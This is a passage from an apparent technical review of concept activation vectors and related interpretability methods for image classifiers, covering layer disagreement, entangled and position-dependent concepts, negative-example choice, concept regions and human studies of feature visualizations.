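The difference of means made the layers agree more on the synthetic images, but from the second step back it made them agree less on ImageNet. Aslam and colleagues suspect that it gives a worse vector on complex tasks, for which they recommend the support vector machine. The choice of classifier therefore affects the disagreement but does not fully explain it. Agreement also tends to fall with distance from the output, so to save computation Aslam and colleagues propose substituting the penultimate layer only for the last few layers before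 it.

The penultimate layer is an awkward standard for comparison because it is one of the layers where a single CAV can only give a score of 0 or 1. Other layers may agree closely with it only because their scores are also extreme. The SCDB results also don't establish that the scores on which the layers agree match the rules that define the classes.

In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) instead build one vector for the whole network. They compute an ordinary CAV in each layer and compress them to the same length. A second model learns to give similar codes to CAVs for the same concept from different layers, and a third merges these codes into one. A decoder for each layer then translates the merged code back into a vector of the right size for that layer, from which they calculate a TCAV score as usual.

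The scores vary much less across layers. In GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the score for "dotted" in the zebra class fell from 0.218 to 0.019, and for "striped" it fell from 0.185 to 0.042. But He and colleagues largely trained the merging model to do this. Its training objective includes the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, with three times the weight of the term that keeps the vectors close to the originals.

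It is less clear whether the scores became more accurate. He et al. report that irrelevant concepts no longer get inflated scores, and in GoogLeNet the new average for the zebra class was 0.70 for stripes and 0.50 for zigzags. But in ResNet50V2 both averaged 0.60, and in MobileNetV2 zigzags scored slightly higher than stripes (0.63 against 0.60). They tested the method only on networks trained on ImageNet, where the correct scores are unknown. If the layers represent different parts of a concept, merging their vectors also hides a difference that the analyst might want to know about.

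### Red triangles

A CAV takes its name from its concept examples, but it may also represent other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV for one concept entangled with a second concept if activations of images that show the second concept align with the CAV more than activations of images that don't. They trained networks on three versions of the simple dataset:

- In E1, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
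- In E2, triangles can have any colour, but no other shape can be red.
- In E3, all triangles are red and all red objects are triangles.

The comparison of CAVs used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in E1 and a small positive similarity in E2. In E3, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept from different runs.

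CAVs for different colours had negative similarities, which Nicolson and colleagues take as a sign that the network has encoded "red" as "red, not green and not blue". The way CAVs are computed could produce the same pattern. Suppose the network represents three equally common colours by perpendicular directions of equal length. The random negative examples contain all three, so the difference of means for "red" points towards red and away from green and blue. The similarity between any two of the colour CAVs is then −1/2, although the network's own directions are perpendicular. With k colours it is −1/(k − 1), or −0.2 for the six colours of the standard version. This fits Nicolson and colleagues' observation that the negative similarities are weaker with more colours.

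Entanglement also affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers in E1, as they should. In E2, "red" also had a high score. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. They conclude that the network probably doesn't use red, because it recognized the striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them.

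This conclusion doesn't follow from the accuracy. In E2, every red object is a triangle, so a network can use red as evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. For example, a network might give each object 6 points if it is a striped triangle and another 4 if it is striped and red, and report a striped triangle when the total is above 3. A blue striped triangle gets 6 points, a red one 10 and a blue striped square 0, so all the answers are correct. Using colour would cause an error only on a red striped square, which would get 4 points, and the dataset contains none. The correct answers for blue and green triangles show that the network doesn't need red, but it may still use red when it is present.

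The probe set is a better reason to distrust the score. Nicolson and colleagues used only combinations that occur in the dataset, so every red example in E2 was a red triangle. A vector from random images towards these examples points partly towards "triangle", whatever the network does with colour. The score for "red" would therefore probably be high even if the network ignored colour for this class, so it can't show whether the network uses colour.

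Changing an object's colour and watching the output would show how much colour affects the network. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) did this for a simpler task in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Been Kim, who had led the work on TCAV, was a co-author. Each image showed one red or green bar, and the class was the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical. The team varied how often each colour went with each class. For every test image, they drew a copy with the other colour and recorded how much the network's output, which lies between 0 and 1, changed. The average change is the true effect of colour on this network.

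| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Orientation determined the class of every bar, so colour was unnecessary, but three of the networks used it anyway. The second row is the closest to E2. Its green bars are almost all vertical and its red bars can have either orientation, just as every red object in E2 is a triangle and the blue objects can be any shape. The first row supports Nicolson and colleagues' suspicion, since the TCAV score was well above 0.5 although recolouring made no difference. Both explanations of the score for red in E2 therefore remain possible, and drawing some red striped squares would help to decide between them.

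The last two columns of the table have different scales. A TCAV score of 1.00 is consistent with an effect of 0.58 because the score doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivities. Even the 0.76 in the first row might reflect a real sensitivity too small to change the output noticeably. An analyst who read that score as a measure of importance would still be wrong about that network.

### Stripes on the left

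A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the picture. Each channel produces a spatial map, so stripes on the left produce different activations from stripes on the right. If most of the concept examples show stripes on the left, the CAV will represent "stripes on the left", even though it is labeled "stripes".

Nicolson and colleagues make this visible with a quantity they call the spatial norm. They arrange the entries of the CAV by position and channel, like the activations, and calculate for each position (i, j)

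s(i, j) = √( Σ v(i, j, k)² ),

where the sum runs over all channels k. For example, in a layer with two positions and two channels, a CAV might have the entries (3, 4) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. Its spatial norms are 5 and 0. Because of the zeros, nothing on the right can affect the concept sensitivity. A plain average over the channels would be less reliable, because the entries (3, −3) average to zero but can contribute a lot to the sensitivity.

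When the concept examples were spread over the whole image, the spatial norms were even only when averaged over many CAVs. Each CAV for stripes in ResNet-50 had its own uneven pattern, which depended on the random negative examples. When all the examples had the concept on one side, the norms were high on that side and near zero in parts of the other side.

CAVs for a concept in one part of the image can be used to test whether a network treats that concept the same way everywhere. Nicolson and colleagues added classes such as "striped triangles on the left" to Elements and computed separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right. For this class, "stripes left" and "triangle left" had high TCAV scores, while the scores for the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The network had to learn position to do well on this class, so the scores were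 consistent with the rule that defines it.

Nicolson and colleagues ran a similar test on photographs, greying out either the middle or the edges. For some ImageNet classes, including "anemone fish", at least one concept scored above the random average in one version and below it in the other. No known rule determines the correct scores for these photographs, and half-grey pictures are unlike anything in ordinary photo collections. A vision transformer they trained on Elements also gave different scores for left and right, though the gap was much smaller than in ResNet-50. Spatial norms don't work for transformers, so an analyst would have to find such a dependence on position by comparing scores. Nicolson and colleagues based recommendations on all three findings and tried them on a skin cancer classifier.

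### From drawn shapes to photographs and large models

Tests on synthetic images can prove that a fault is possible, but its frequency on Elements is a poor guide to its frequency elsewhere. For example, the 23 per cent of pairs with poor agreement between layers depends on the dataset's particular 69 classes and ten concepts. Concepts are also harder to separate in photographs. An object in Elements has exactly one colour and one texture, whereas a real field has grass, earth and perhaps a fence. In ResNet-50, the CAVs most similar to "field" were those for "grass" and "earth", and it is hard to say how much of that similarity is an error.

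Goyal and colleagues used more realistic images in two further experiments. In one, they pasted a cut-out object into pictures of bathrooms and showers. When the object appeared in 60 per cent of the bathrooms and 40 per cent of the showers, adding or removing it changed the output by 0.13 on average, but its TCAV score was 0.72. In the other, they trained networks to tell women from men in photographs of faces. When 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men had blonde hair, changing the hair colour had an effect of about 0.05, but the TCAV score was 0.76. They changed the hair with an image generator, so the effect in this experiment is an estimate. Misleadingly high scores therefore also occur with images other than drawings, although the researchers set the correlation in both experiments.

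High accuracy is also weak evidence that the concepts in more elaborate systems are meaningful. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines bottlenecks that developers add to an already trained network, using Elements among other datasets. Accuracy on the final task rises with the number of random concept vectors, so a bottleneck can classify well with meaningless concepts.

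The networks in these experiments also have few concepts to represent. The network for the simple version of Elements has 64 channels per layer and ten concepts, and Nicolson and colleagues note that it has more neurons than features. Superposition is therefore unnecessary. In a large model, a CAV may mix concepts that never occur together in the data, because they share neurons. Networks trained on Elements do not show how common this is.

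## What concept classifiers learn from photographs

A classifier that separates photographs of horses from other photographs may be detecting horses, pasture or both. With drawn shapes, the experimenter decides which concepts occur together, but in photo collections horses mostly stand on grass, and nobody has a full list of what else tends to appear with them. Analysts usually judge a CAV by how accurately its classifier sorts new images, but a classifier can be accurate even when its CAV largely represents something other than the intended concept, a problem called poor concept alignment.

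### Classifiers trained on false positives

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurate a concept classifier can be when none of its training images shows the concept. They used a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from the Broden collection, including buildings, dogs and cars. For each kind, they trained an ordinary classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. All 148 separated their training images perfectly. This means little, because a flat boundary can divide the images in almost any way when the layer has far more values than there are images.

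They then ran each classifier on more images without the object until it had wrongly accepted 50. They used these false positives as the "concept" examples for a new classifier and kept the same 50 negative examples. On new images, half of which contained the object, the ordinary classifiers were right 81 per cent of the time on average, and the classifiers trained on false positives were right 74 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the classifiers trained without the concept gained 24 points over guessing, compared with 31 for the ordinary classifiers.

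The false positives give some idea of what the classifiers had learned. Those for "building" suggested that the classifier relied on sky, and those for "car" contained roads and buildings. Those for "dog" seemed to share features of living animals. This is a milder error, since a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog because of its fur has still learned a real feature of dogs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues count any feature that predicts the concept without being necessary for it as a spurious correlation, so the 74 per cent figure includes features like fur as well as roads. In both cases, accuracy does little to show whether a CAV represents the concept or things that resemble or accompany it.

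Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also compared the directions of the two vectors. The mean cosine similarity between an ordinary CAV and its false-positive counterpart was 0.62, while the most similar pair of different objects, "countertop" and "toilet", reached 0.54. They conclude that spurious correlations account for much of the ordinary classifiers' accuracy.

The similarity is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because it partly results from the procedure. The ordinary classifier was used to select the false positives, so they all lie on the concept side of its boundary, and all 50 negative examples lie on the other side. The ordinary CAV therefore already separates the new training examples without error, and training unsurprisingly ends near it.

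Sharing negative examples makes the two CAVs more similar. Suppose the CAVs were p − n and q − n, where p, q and n are the mean activations of three batches of 50 random photographs. These vectors share only n. If V is the total variance of the activations, their expected dot product is V/50 and the expected squared length of each is 2V/50, so their cosine similarity would be about 0.5 even without a concept. The experiment used logistic regression, so this figure is only a rough guide, but 0.62 is not far above it. In *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) kept the concept the same, redrew the negative examples and found average similarities between 0.59 and 0.86 in four image and language models. A similarity of 0.62 is within this range for vectors that share half of their training data. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained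 to separate random concept-free photographs from the same 50 negatives.

The choice of false positives also raises the accuracy, because the classifier that selected them was trained on pictures of real horses. Accuracy is still an unreliable test, since a vector computed without any pictures of horses is almost as accurate as one computed with them.

### Measures of concept alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures that should expose a classifier that relies on the background:

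- Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random images that don't contain the concept. A horse may then appear in a kitchen.
- The segmentation score is the share of the evidence for the concept that comes from the object itself. At each position of the layer, the activations multiplied by the CAV's entries, plus an equal share of the classifier's constant term, give that position's contribution. If the positive contributions add up to 3 on the horse and 7 on the grass, the score is 0.3.
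- Augmentation robustness measures how little the classifier responds to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If a change moves the activations by Δ and the CAV v has length 1, the score is 1 − |v·Δ|/‖Δ‖, averaged over images.

The study compared ordinary classifiers and differences of means with vectors trained on segmentation masks, which mark the outline of the object. A mask-trained vector's contribution should be high at positions on the object and low elsewhere. A mixed vector is the average of an ordinary vector and a mask-trained one. Each vector also had a position-independent version, which gives a channel the same weight everywhere in the image.

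| Type of CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary, position-independent | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Difference of means, position-independent | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Mask-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
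| Mask-trained, position-independent | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Mixed, position-independent | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The mask-trained vectors scored highest on all three measures of alignment and lowest on ordinary accuracy. Position independence improved ordinary and hard accuracy for every type in the table, perhaps partly because it removes a shortcut. Many CAVs for "building" relied on the upper corners of the picture, probably as a sign of sky, and the position-independent ones relied on those corners much less.

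Even the best hard accuracy is only about 11 points above guessing. Part of the drop may come from the network, which may be less reliable at recognizing a horse pasted into a kitchen, so the figures need a ceiling for comparison. The segmentation score needs a baseline, because evidence spread evenly over the picture would score the object's share of the area. The robustness scores are the least informative. In a layer with 100,000 values, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given change and would score about 0.997, higher than every vector in the table. A high score can therefore mean that a CAV is insensitive to all changes in the image, not just to changes in the background.

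The vectors still captured something about the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With every type of CAV they tried, moving the activations towards "dog" raised the class score about 70 per cent of the time for dog breeds and about 50 per cent of the time for most other classes. In several late layers, dog breeds did not show this higher rate. The team attributes this to poor alignment rather than low accuracy, because classifiers generally become more accurate in later layers. Choosing a layer by accuracy can therefore give an analyst a worse CAV.

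### Why the best classifier can point the wrong way

A classifier can miss the concept's direction even when nothing else in the images is correlated with the concept. In the two-neuron example from the first section, a support vector machine returned (1, −1) for stripes instead of (1, 0). How far a classifier turns away from the concept depends on the noise. Suppose the two neurons have the activations

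x₁ = s + n + e₁ and x₂ = n + e₂,

where s is 1 if the image shows stripes and 0 if not. The shared noise n, here the brightness of the image, has variance ν², and each neuron has its own noise, e₁ or e₂, with variance σ². Stripes change only the first neuron, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). A classifier with weights (1, w) computes

x₁ + wx₂ = s + (1 + w)n + e₁ + we₂.

Stripes contribute the same amount for any w, so the best classifier is the one with the least noise. The variance of the noise is

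(1 + w)²ν² + (1 + w²)σ²,

which is smallest at w = −ν²/(ν² + σ²). If the neurons have no noise of their own, w is −1. The best classifier is then (1, −1) again, 45 degrees away from the concept. If the shared noise and the neurons' own noise are equally strong, w is −0.5. The difference of means gives (1, 0) on average in all these cases, because n has the same mean with and without stripes.

This gap affects TCAV scores. If a class score rises with the second neuron and doesn't depend on the first, its gradient is (0, 1). Adding stripes doesn't change the class score, so the sensitivity along the concept's direction is 0. Along the classifier's direction, (1, −1), the sensitivity is −1 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which wrongly suggests that stripes always lower the class score.

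*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proves that classifiers diverge in this way for shared noise in almost any direction. It also shows that a classifier's weights depend on the units of measurement. If one neuron's activations become 1,000 times larger, so does the concept's effect on that neuron. The difference of means grows by the same factor, as it should, but an unregularized logistic regression divides the neuron's weight by 1,000.

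Pahde and colleagues measured the gap in trained networks using images for which they could calculate the right direction. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and drew birds whose class depended on a single body part, such as the beak. For each image, they computed the activations with and without the concept and took the difference as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the support vector machine's direction was. The support vector machine was better at distinguishing images with the concept from images without it.

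On the birds, the network had to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. The difference of means gave scores of exactly 0 or 1 in all three networks tested. The classifiers gave less extreme scores in two of them and equally extreme scores in the third.

Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to reduce networks' reliance on a shortcut, retraining them with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV. Before retraining, an attribution method assigned 62 per cent of the relevance in VGG16 to the timestamp. Retraining with a support vector machine's CAV reduced this to 55 per cent, and with the difference of means to 26 per cent. But on brightened X-rays, logistic regression raised the accuracy of another network, ResNet-18, from 48 to 74 per cent, while the difference of means raised it to only 67 per cent. On the skin images, the difference of means lowered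 ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures without timestamps by 8 percentage points.

*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction found by ridge regression, a classifier with a penalty on large weights, approaches that of the difference of means as the penalty grows. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifiers for deciding whether an image contains a concept, and recommend the difference of means for applications that depend on the concept's direction.

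### Concepts that come together

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the lowest hard accuracy for the difference of means, which had won most of Pahde and colleagues' tests. The two results are compatible. A researcher who adds a timestamp to an otherwise unchanged picture can isolate its effect, whereas a real concept brings its companions along. If the effects of different concepts on the activations simply add up, the difference of means is, on average,

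the concept's own effect + the sum, over other concepts, of (how common it is with the concept − how common it is without it) × its effect.

If 90 per cent of the horse photographs show grass and 30 per cent of the negative examples do, the difference-of-means vector for "horse" contains 0.6 times the effect of grass. Adding more photographs in the same proportions won't change that. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary classifiers became more accurate with larger training sets, but the difference of means did not. Training on a few photographs of horses on a beach can lower the weight a classifier gives to grass, but those photographs barely change an average.

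Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem using celebrity portraits in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They computed a difference-of-means CAV for "necktie", added it to a portrait's encoding in an image generator and generated a new image. The new image added a necktie to the person, but also a moustache and glasses.

In a controlled version, they added a timestamp to 40 per cent of the portraits of blond people and to 0.5 per cent of the others, so that a network would learn it as a shortcut for blond hair. A white box appeared in half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, which by the formula above adds 0.4 times the box's effect to the timestamp's CAV. Removing this CAV's direction from the network's activations made the network slightly better on portraits with timestamps but much worse on clean ones, because the removal damaged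 other information that the network needed.

Their remedy is to compute the CAVs for all labelled concepts together and penalize any that are not perpendicular. With C as the matrix whose rows are the CAVs and I as the identity matrix, the penalty is

α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where α sets its strength. In the timestamp experiment, they gave the most entangled pairs 100 times the weight of the others. The corrected vector suppressed the shortcut with far less damage on clean portraits, and the corrected "necktie" vector added a necktie without the moustache.

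These outcomes are better evidence than the angles between the vectors, since random directions in a large layer are almost perpendicular too. However, the method can separate only concepts for which the analyst has labels, so it does not help with a co-occurring concept that nobody thought of. It also assumes that different concepts should have perpendicular directions, although a network might use some of the same neurons to represent beards and moustaches. When the penalty was too strong, the CAVs became perpendicular but no longer identified their concepts.

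### The choice of negative examples

For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues prove that the expected CAV is

μ(concept) − μ(negative),

where each μ is the mean activation of the distribution that the examples come from. The negative examples therefore contribute as much to the vector as the concept examples do, however many of them the analyst draws.

For example, suppose three neurons respond to texture in general, to stripes and to dots. Striped images have a mean activation of (3, 2, 0), dotted images (3, 0, 2) and random photographs (1, 0, 0). Against random photographs, the vector for stripes is (2, 2, 0), which weights texture and stripes equally. Against dotted images, as in one of Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs, it is (0, 2, −2), which has no texture component but gives stripes and dots equal and opposite weights. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.5.

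For negative examples, *ConEx* (2026) uses image regions that show other concepts instead of random photographs. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes a variant that drops the negative examples and averages only the concept examples. This avoids the random choice but is equivalent to setting the negative mean to zero, so everything that all images have in common stays in the vector. In the example, the variant gives (3, 2, 0) for stripes and (3, 0, 2) for dots, with a similarity of 0.69, mostly due to texture.

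To explore the worst case, Schnoor and colleagues built an attack on TCAV. They chose a sign for each class's sensitivities and optimized the CAV to produce it. In ResNet-18, this shifted the sensitivities of three classes in the chosen directions. The attack shows that TCAV has no safeguard against a badly chosen CAV. But it works on activations instead of real photographs, so it doesn't establish that someone could get any desired score by picking suitable negative images.

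### Another collection of photographs

Analysts often take both halves of the probe set from whatever labelled collection is available. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of collection matters by explaining the same network with two collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The network was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 scene types. For each of 32 concepts reasonably common in both collections, they computed one CAV from each collection.

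Both sets of CAVs recognized their concepts well. A randomly chosen image with the concept ranked above one without it 92 per cent of the time for ADE20k and 88 per cent for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

Both vectors could be right despite such a low similarity. If each consists of a common part and a part peculiar to its collection, and the peculiar parts are unrelated, the similarity is roughly the common part's share of the squared length, which here would be 8 per cent. The common part could be the concept itself, and the rest might not interfere with recognizing it. But a TCAV score depends on the whole vector, so the peculiar parts can easily determine its sign.

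Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar differences with other concept-based methods. One method, NetDissect, labels each neuron with the concept that best matches its activations. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels when used with ADE20k and with Pascal. It labeled one neuron a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. When the team approximated the network's outputs with a weighted list of concepts, "dog" was among the most important concepts for cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's.

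They advise using a probe set that resembles the network's training data. This is often impossible because few labelled collections exist, and such a probe set wouldn't separate concepts that also occur together in the training data. Pfau and colleagues recommend including the same number of images from every class in the examples for each concept. This prevents a CAV for "red" from becoming a CAV for fire engines, but doesn't balance anything that has no class label.

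Tětková and colleagues found a smaller gap between collections. They used a transformer network to compute CAVs for five kinds of object, including cats and bicycles, from Wikimedia Commons and from Pascal. The similarity between CAVs from the two collections was 0.15 to 0.5, compared with 0.7 to 0.85 when they redrew only the negative examples. In later layers, classifiers trained on the Wikimedia images still correctly classified 65 to 97 per cent of the Pascal images, depending on the version of the network. Changing the source of the pictures thus alters the vector much more than a rerun does, so stability across reruns does not show that the vector would be stable across collections.

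They also offer some evidence that CAVs reflect meaning. They took three concepts at a time, two from the same family and one from outside it, such as apple, orange and football, and checked which two CAVs were most similar. For fruit and motor vehicles, the related pair was the most similar about 90 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Pictures of apples and oranges may also share backgrounds, so the result doesn't show whether the CAVs reflect the fruit or its usual surroundings.

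### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "the network recognized a bathroom by its bathtub" assumes that the network can recognize bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to detect such concepts from the features of a ResNet-18. They scored the classifiers with normalized average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with the concept above the others and corrects for how common the concept is.

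| | Median score of the concepts | Median score of the classes they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Attributes of birds, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The pattern also held for individual explanations. For ten randomly chosen scenes, the team took the five concepts an existing method ranked most important. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43 per cent, all five were harder. Their scores ranged from 40 per cent for "toilet" to 10 for "screen door", with "shower" at 19 and "bathtub" at 11.

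Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. If a network hardly detects bathtubs, they can't be its main evidence for bathrooms, and a high importance for "bathtub" more likely reflects a correlation in the probe set. But the comparison somewhat favors the scene classes, because all of the scene classifier's layers were trained to recognize scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on features learned for another purpose. (Using features from a network trained on scenes instead made no significant difference.) A network may also use weak evidence from many small objects without recognizing any one of them reliably. A low score for a concept is therefore a good reason to doubt an explanation that uses it, but doesn't refute the explanation.

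Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can be easy to learn but irrelevant to the class. The false-positive experiment raises another problem, which is that a concept may seem easy to learn only because its usual background is easy to learn.

### Regions instead of directions

Using a CAV means assuming that the concept corresponds to a single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) points out that nothing in training favours this arrangement. For example, a layer might have activations near (1, 1) for tigers, (−1, −1) for zebras, (1, −1) for lions and (−1, 1) for cows. A straight line can separate each animal from the other three, so the network can classify them all. But the striped animals occupy two opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the plain ones. The difference between the striped and plain means is (0, 0), because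 both groups have the same centre.

They replace the direction with a region that can consist of several clusters. A kernel function k measures how close two activations are, and the concept density at a point a is

ρ(a) = average of k(a, concept examples) − average of k(a, negative examples).

For the concept of stripes, the concept density is positive near the tigers and zebras and negative near the lions and cows. In practice, a kernel support vector machine draws a curved boundary around the concept's region. The TCAR score, which replaces the TCAV score, is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region.

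Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds. The curved boundaries recognized new examples of the concepts substantially more accurately than flat ones, especially in later layers. The researchers also measured how closely the scores correlated with the share of each class's examples that people had labeled as having the concept.

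| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR because the two scores measure different things. TCAR measures the share of a class's images that contain the concept as the layer represents it, without using the gradient of the class score. If the network recognizes zebras by their manes and ignores their stripes, the TCAR score for stripes can still be 1, while a TCAV score computed along the right direction would correctly show no positive effect. The table therefore shows that regions detect a concept's presence well, but it does not show that they explain decisions better.

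A medical example has the same limitation. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and found that they could predict each patient's cancer grade from its activations with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. They take this as a sign that the network had discovered the grading system. But doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so the layer may have just retained those scores. The boundaries were also flat, so the example doesn't show an advantage of regions.

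It is unclear how often the extra flexibility is needed. In Tětková and colleagues' tests on images and text, regions and CAVs had similar accuracy and agreed on more than 80 per cent of examples in later layers. Regions were better at classifying examples of a narrow concept, such as apples, as members of a broader one, such as fruit.

A linear classifier performs poorly when a concept has no single direction, so the analyst can see that something is wrong. Regions help with this problem, but they don't prevent a classifier from learning pasture instead of horses, because a curved boundary can enclose a cluster of pastures as easily as a cluster of horses. Such a classifier performs well, so the analyst may not notice the mistake. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that their explanations are robust to changes of background, but higher accuracy on ordinary test images can't establish this,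 for the same reason it can't for a CAV.

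## Experiments with people

An accurate explanation is still of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. Since 2020, several teams have tested this by asking people to predict something about a network and comparing their accuracy with and without an explanation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the difference as explanation utility:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

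For example, if people are right 60 per cent of the time without an explanation and 67 per cent with one, the utility is 7 percentage points. In a task with two possible answers, a study without a control group would compare the 67 per cent with the 50 per cent expected from guessing and overstate the benefit.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that most later studies build on. Each question concerns one channel of Inception-V1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the channel very strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. In the middle are two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range. The participant picks the one that activates the channel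 more, rates their confidence from 1 to 3 and then learns the right answer.

In the main experiment, 10 people familiar with image networks answered questions about 45 channels. They saw Olah and colleagues' synthetic images in some blocks of questions, natural exemplars in others, and no reference images in the rest. The same group later repeated the comparison online with 260 crowdworkers and fewer channels. The ranges in the table are two standard errors.

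| Reference images | 10 experts in the laboratory | 260 crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural exemplars | 92 ± 2% | 84 ± 3% |
| Synthetic images | 82 ± 4% | 65 ± 3% |
| None | Close to 50% | Not tested |

Synthetic images helped, but the experts made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with natural exemplars. They also took 3.7 seconds longer on average to reach a correct answer and were less often sure of it.

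Another experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 per cent for exemplars and 64 per cent for synthetic images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 91 and 72 per cent, so the extra images helped much more when they were photographs. The 10 experts in this group did not do significantly better than the 13 lay people.

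Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published visualizations are unusually easy to understand. Nine of the 45 channels in the main experiment were hand-picked for clarity, mostly from Olah and colleagues' gallery. People did only slightly better on them than on randomly chosen channels. This is some evidence that published examples are not much easier to understand than others, although nine channels are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

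Exemplars may have an unfair advantage because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that photographs are the right test because users want to know how a network handles natural images. That is a good reason to prefer exemplars in practice, but participants may have just matched similar-looking pictures without understanding the channel.

The synthetic reference images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the team stopped the optimization at the photographs' activation level, the synthetic images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognizable.

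The average also hides large differences between channels. For one channel, 4 of the 10 experts were right with synthetic images and 9 with exemplars. For another, it was the other way round. This suggests that showing both might work better than showing either alone.

### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argue that synthetic images isolate the cause of an activation. If so, someone who has seen them should be able to predict how the activation changes when that cause is removed from a picture. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can.

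The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of it with a plain square, 40 per cent as wide as the image. A program tried every position and kept the two versions with the highest and the lowest remaining activation. Participants had to pick the version that activated the channel more. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, for example, covering the eyes should reduce the activation more than covering the tail.

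The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers and 18 channels. The analysis included 50 people in each of five conditions, all of whom had passed attention checks.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Natural exemplars, a mixture of both kinds, or exemplars blurred outside the most important patch | 66 to 67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

All four kinds of reference image gave a small but significant benefit over none, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The mixture of synthetic images and exemplars was no better than either alone. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

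People without reference images did better than chance because they could guess which parts of a photograph matter. Always choosing the version that leaves more of the main object visible would have been right 63 per cent of the time, as would always choosing the version in which the square covers the more uniform area, such as a patch of sky. People who saw reference images scored only about 4 percentage points higher than these rules, which ignore the channel altogether.

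These results rule out a large advantage for synthetic images, but given the margins of error, a true difference of about 5 points could have gone unnoticed. A square that covers a dog's eyes also usually covers much of its face, so the test can't show whether synthetic images help people tell the two apart. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit on precision. They also found that accuracy tended to be higher when the two versions differed more in activation, so some questions were probably hard for anyone.

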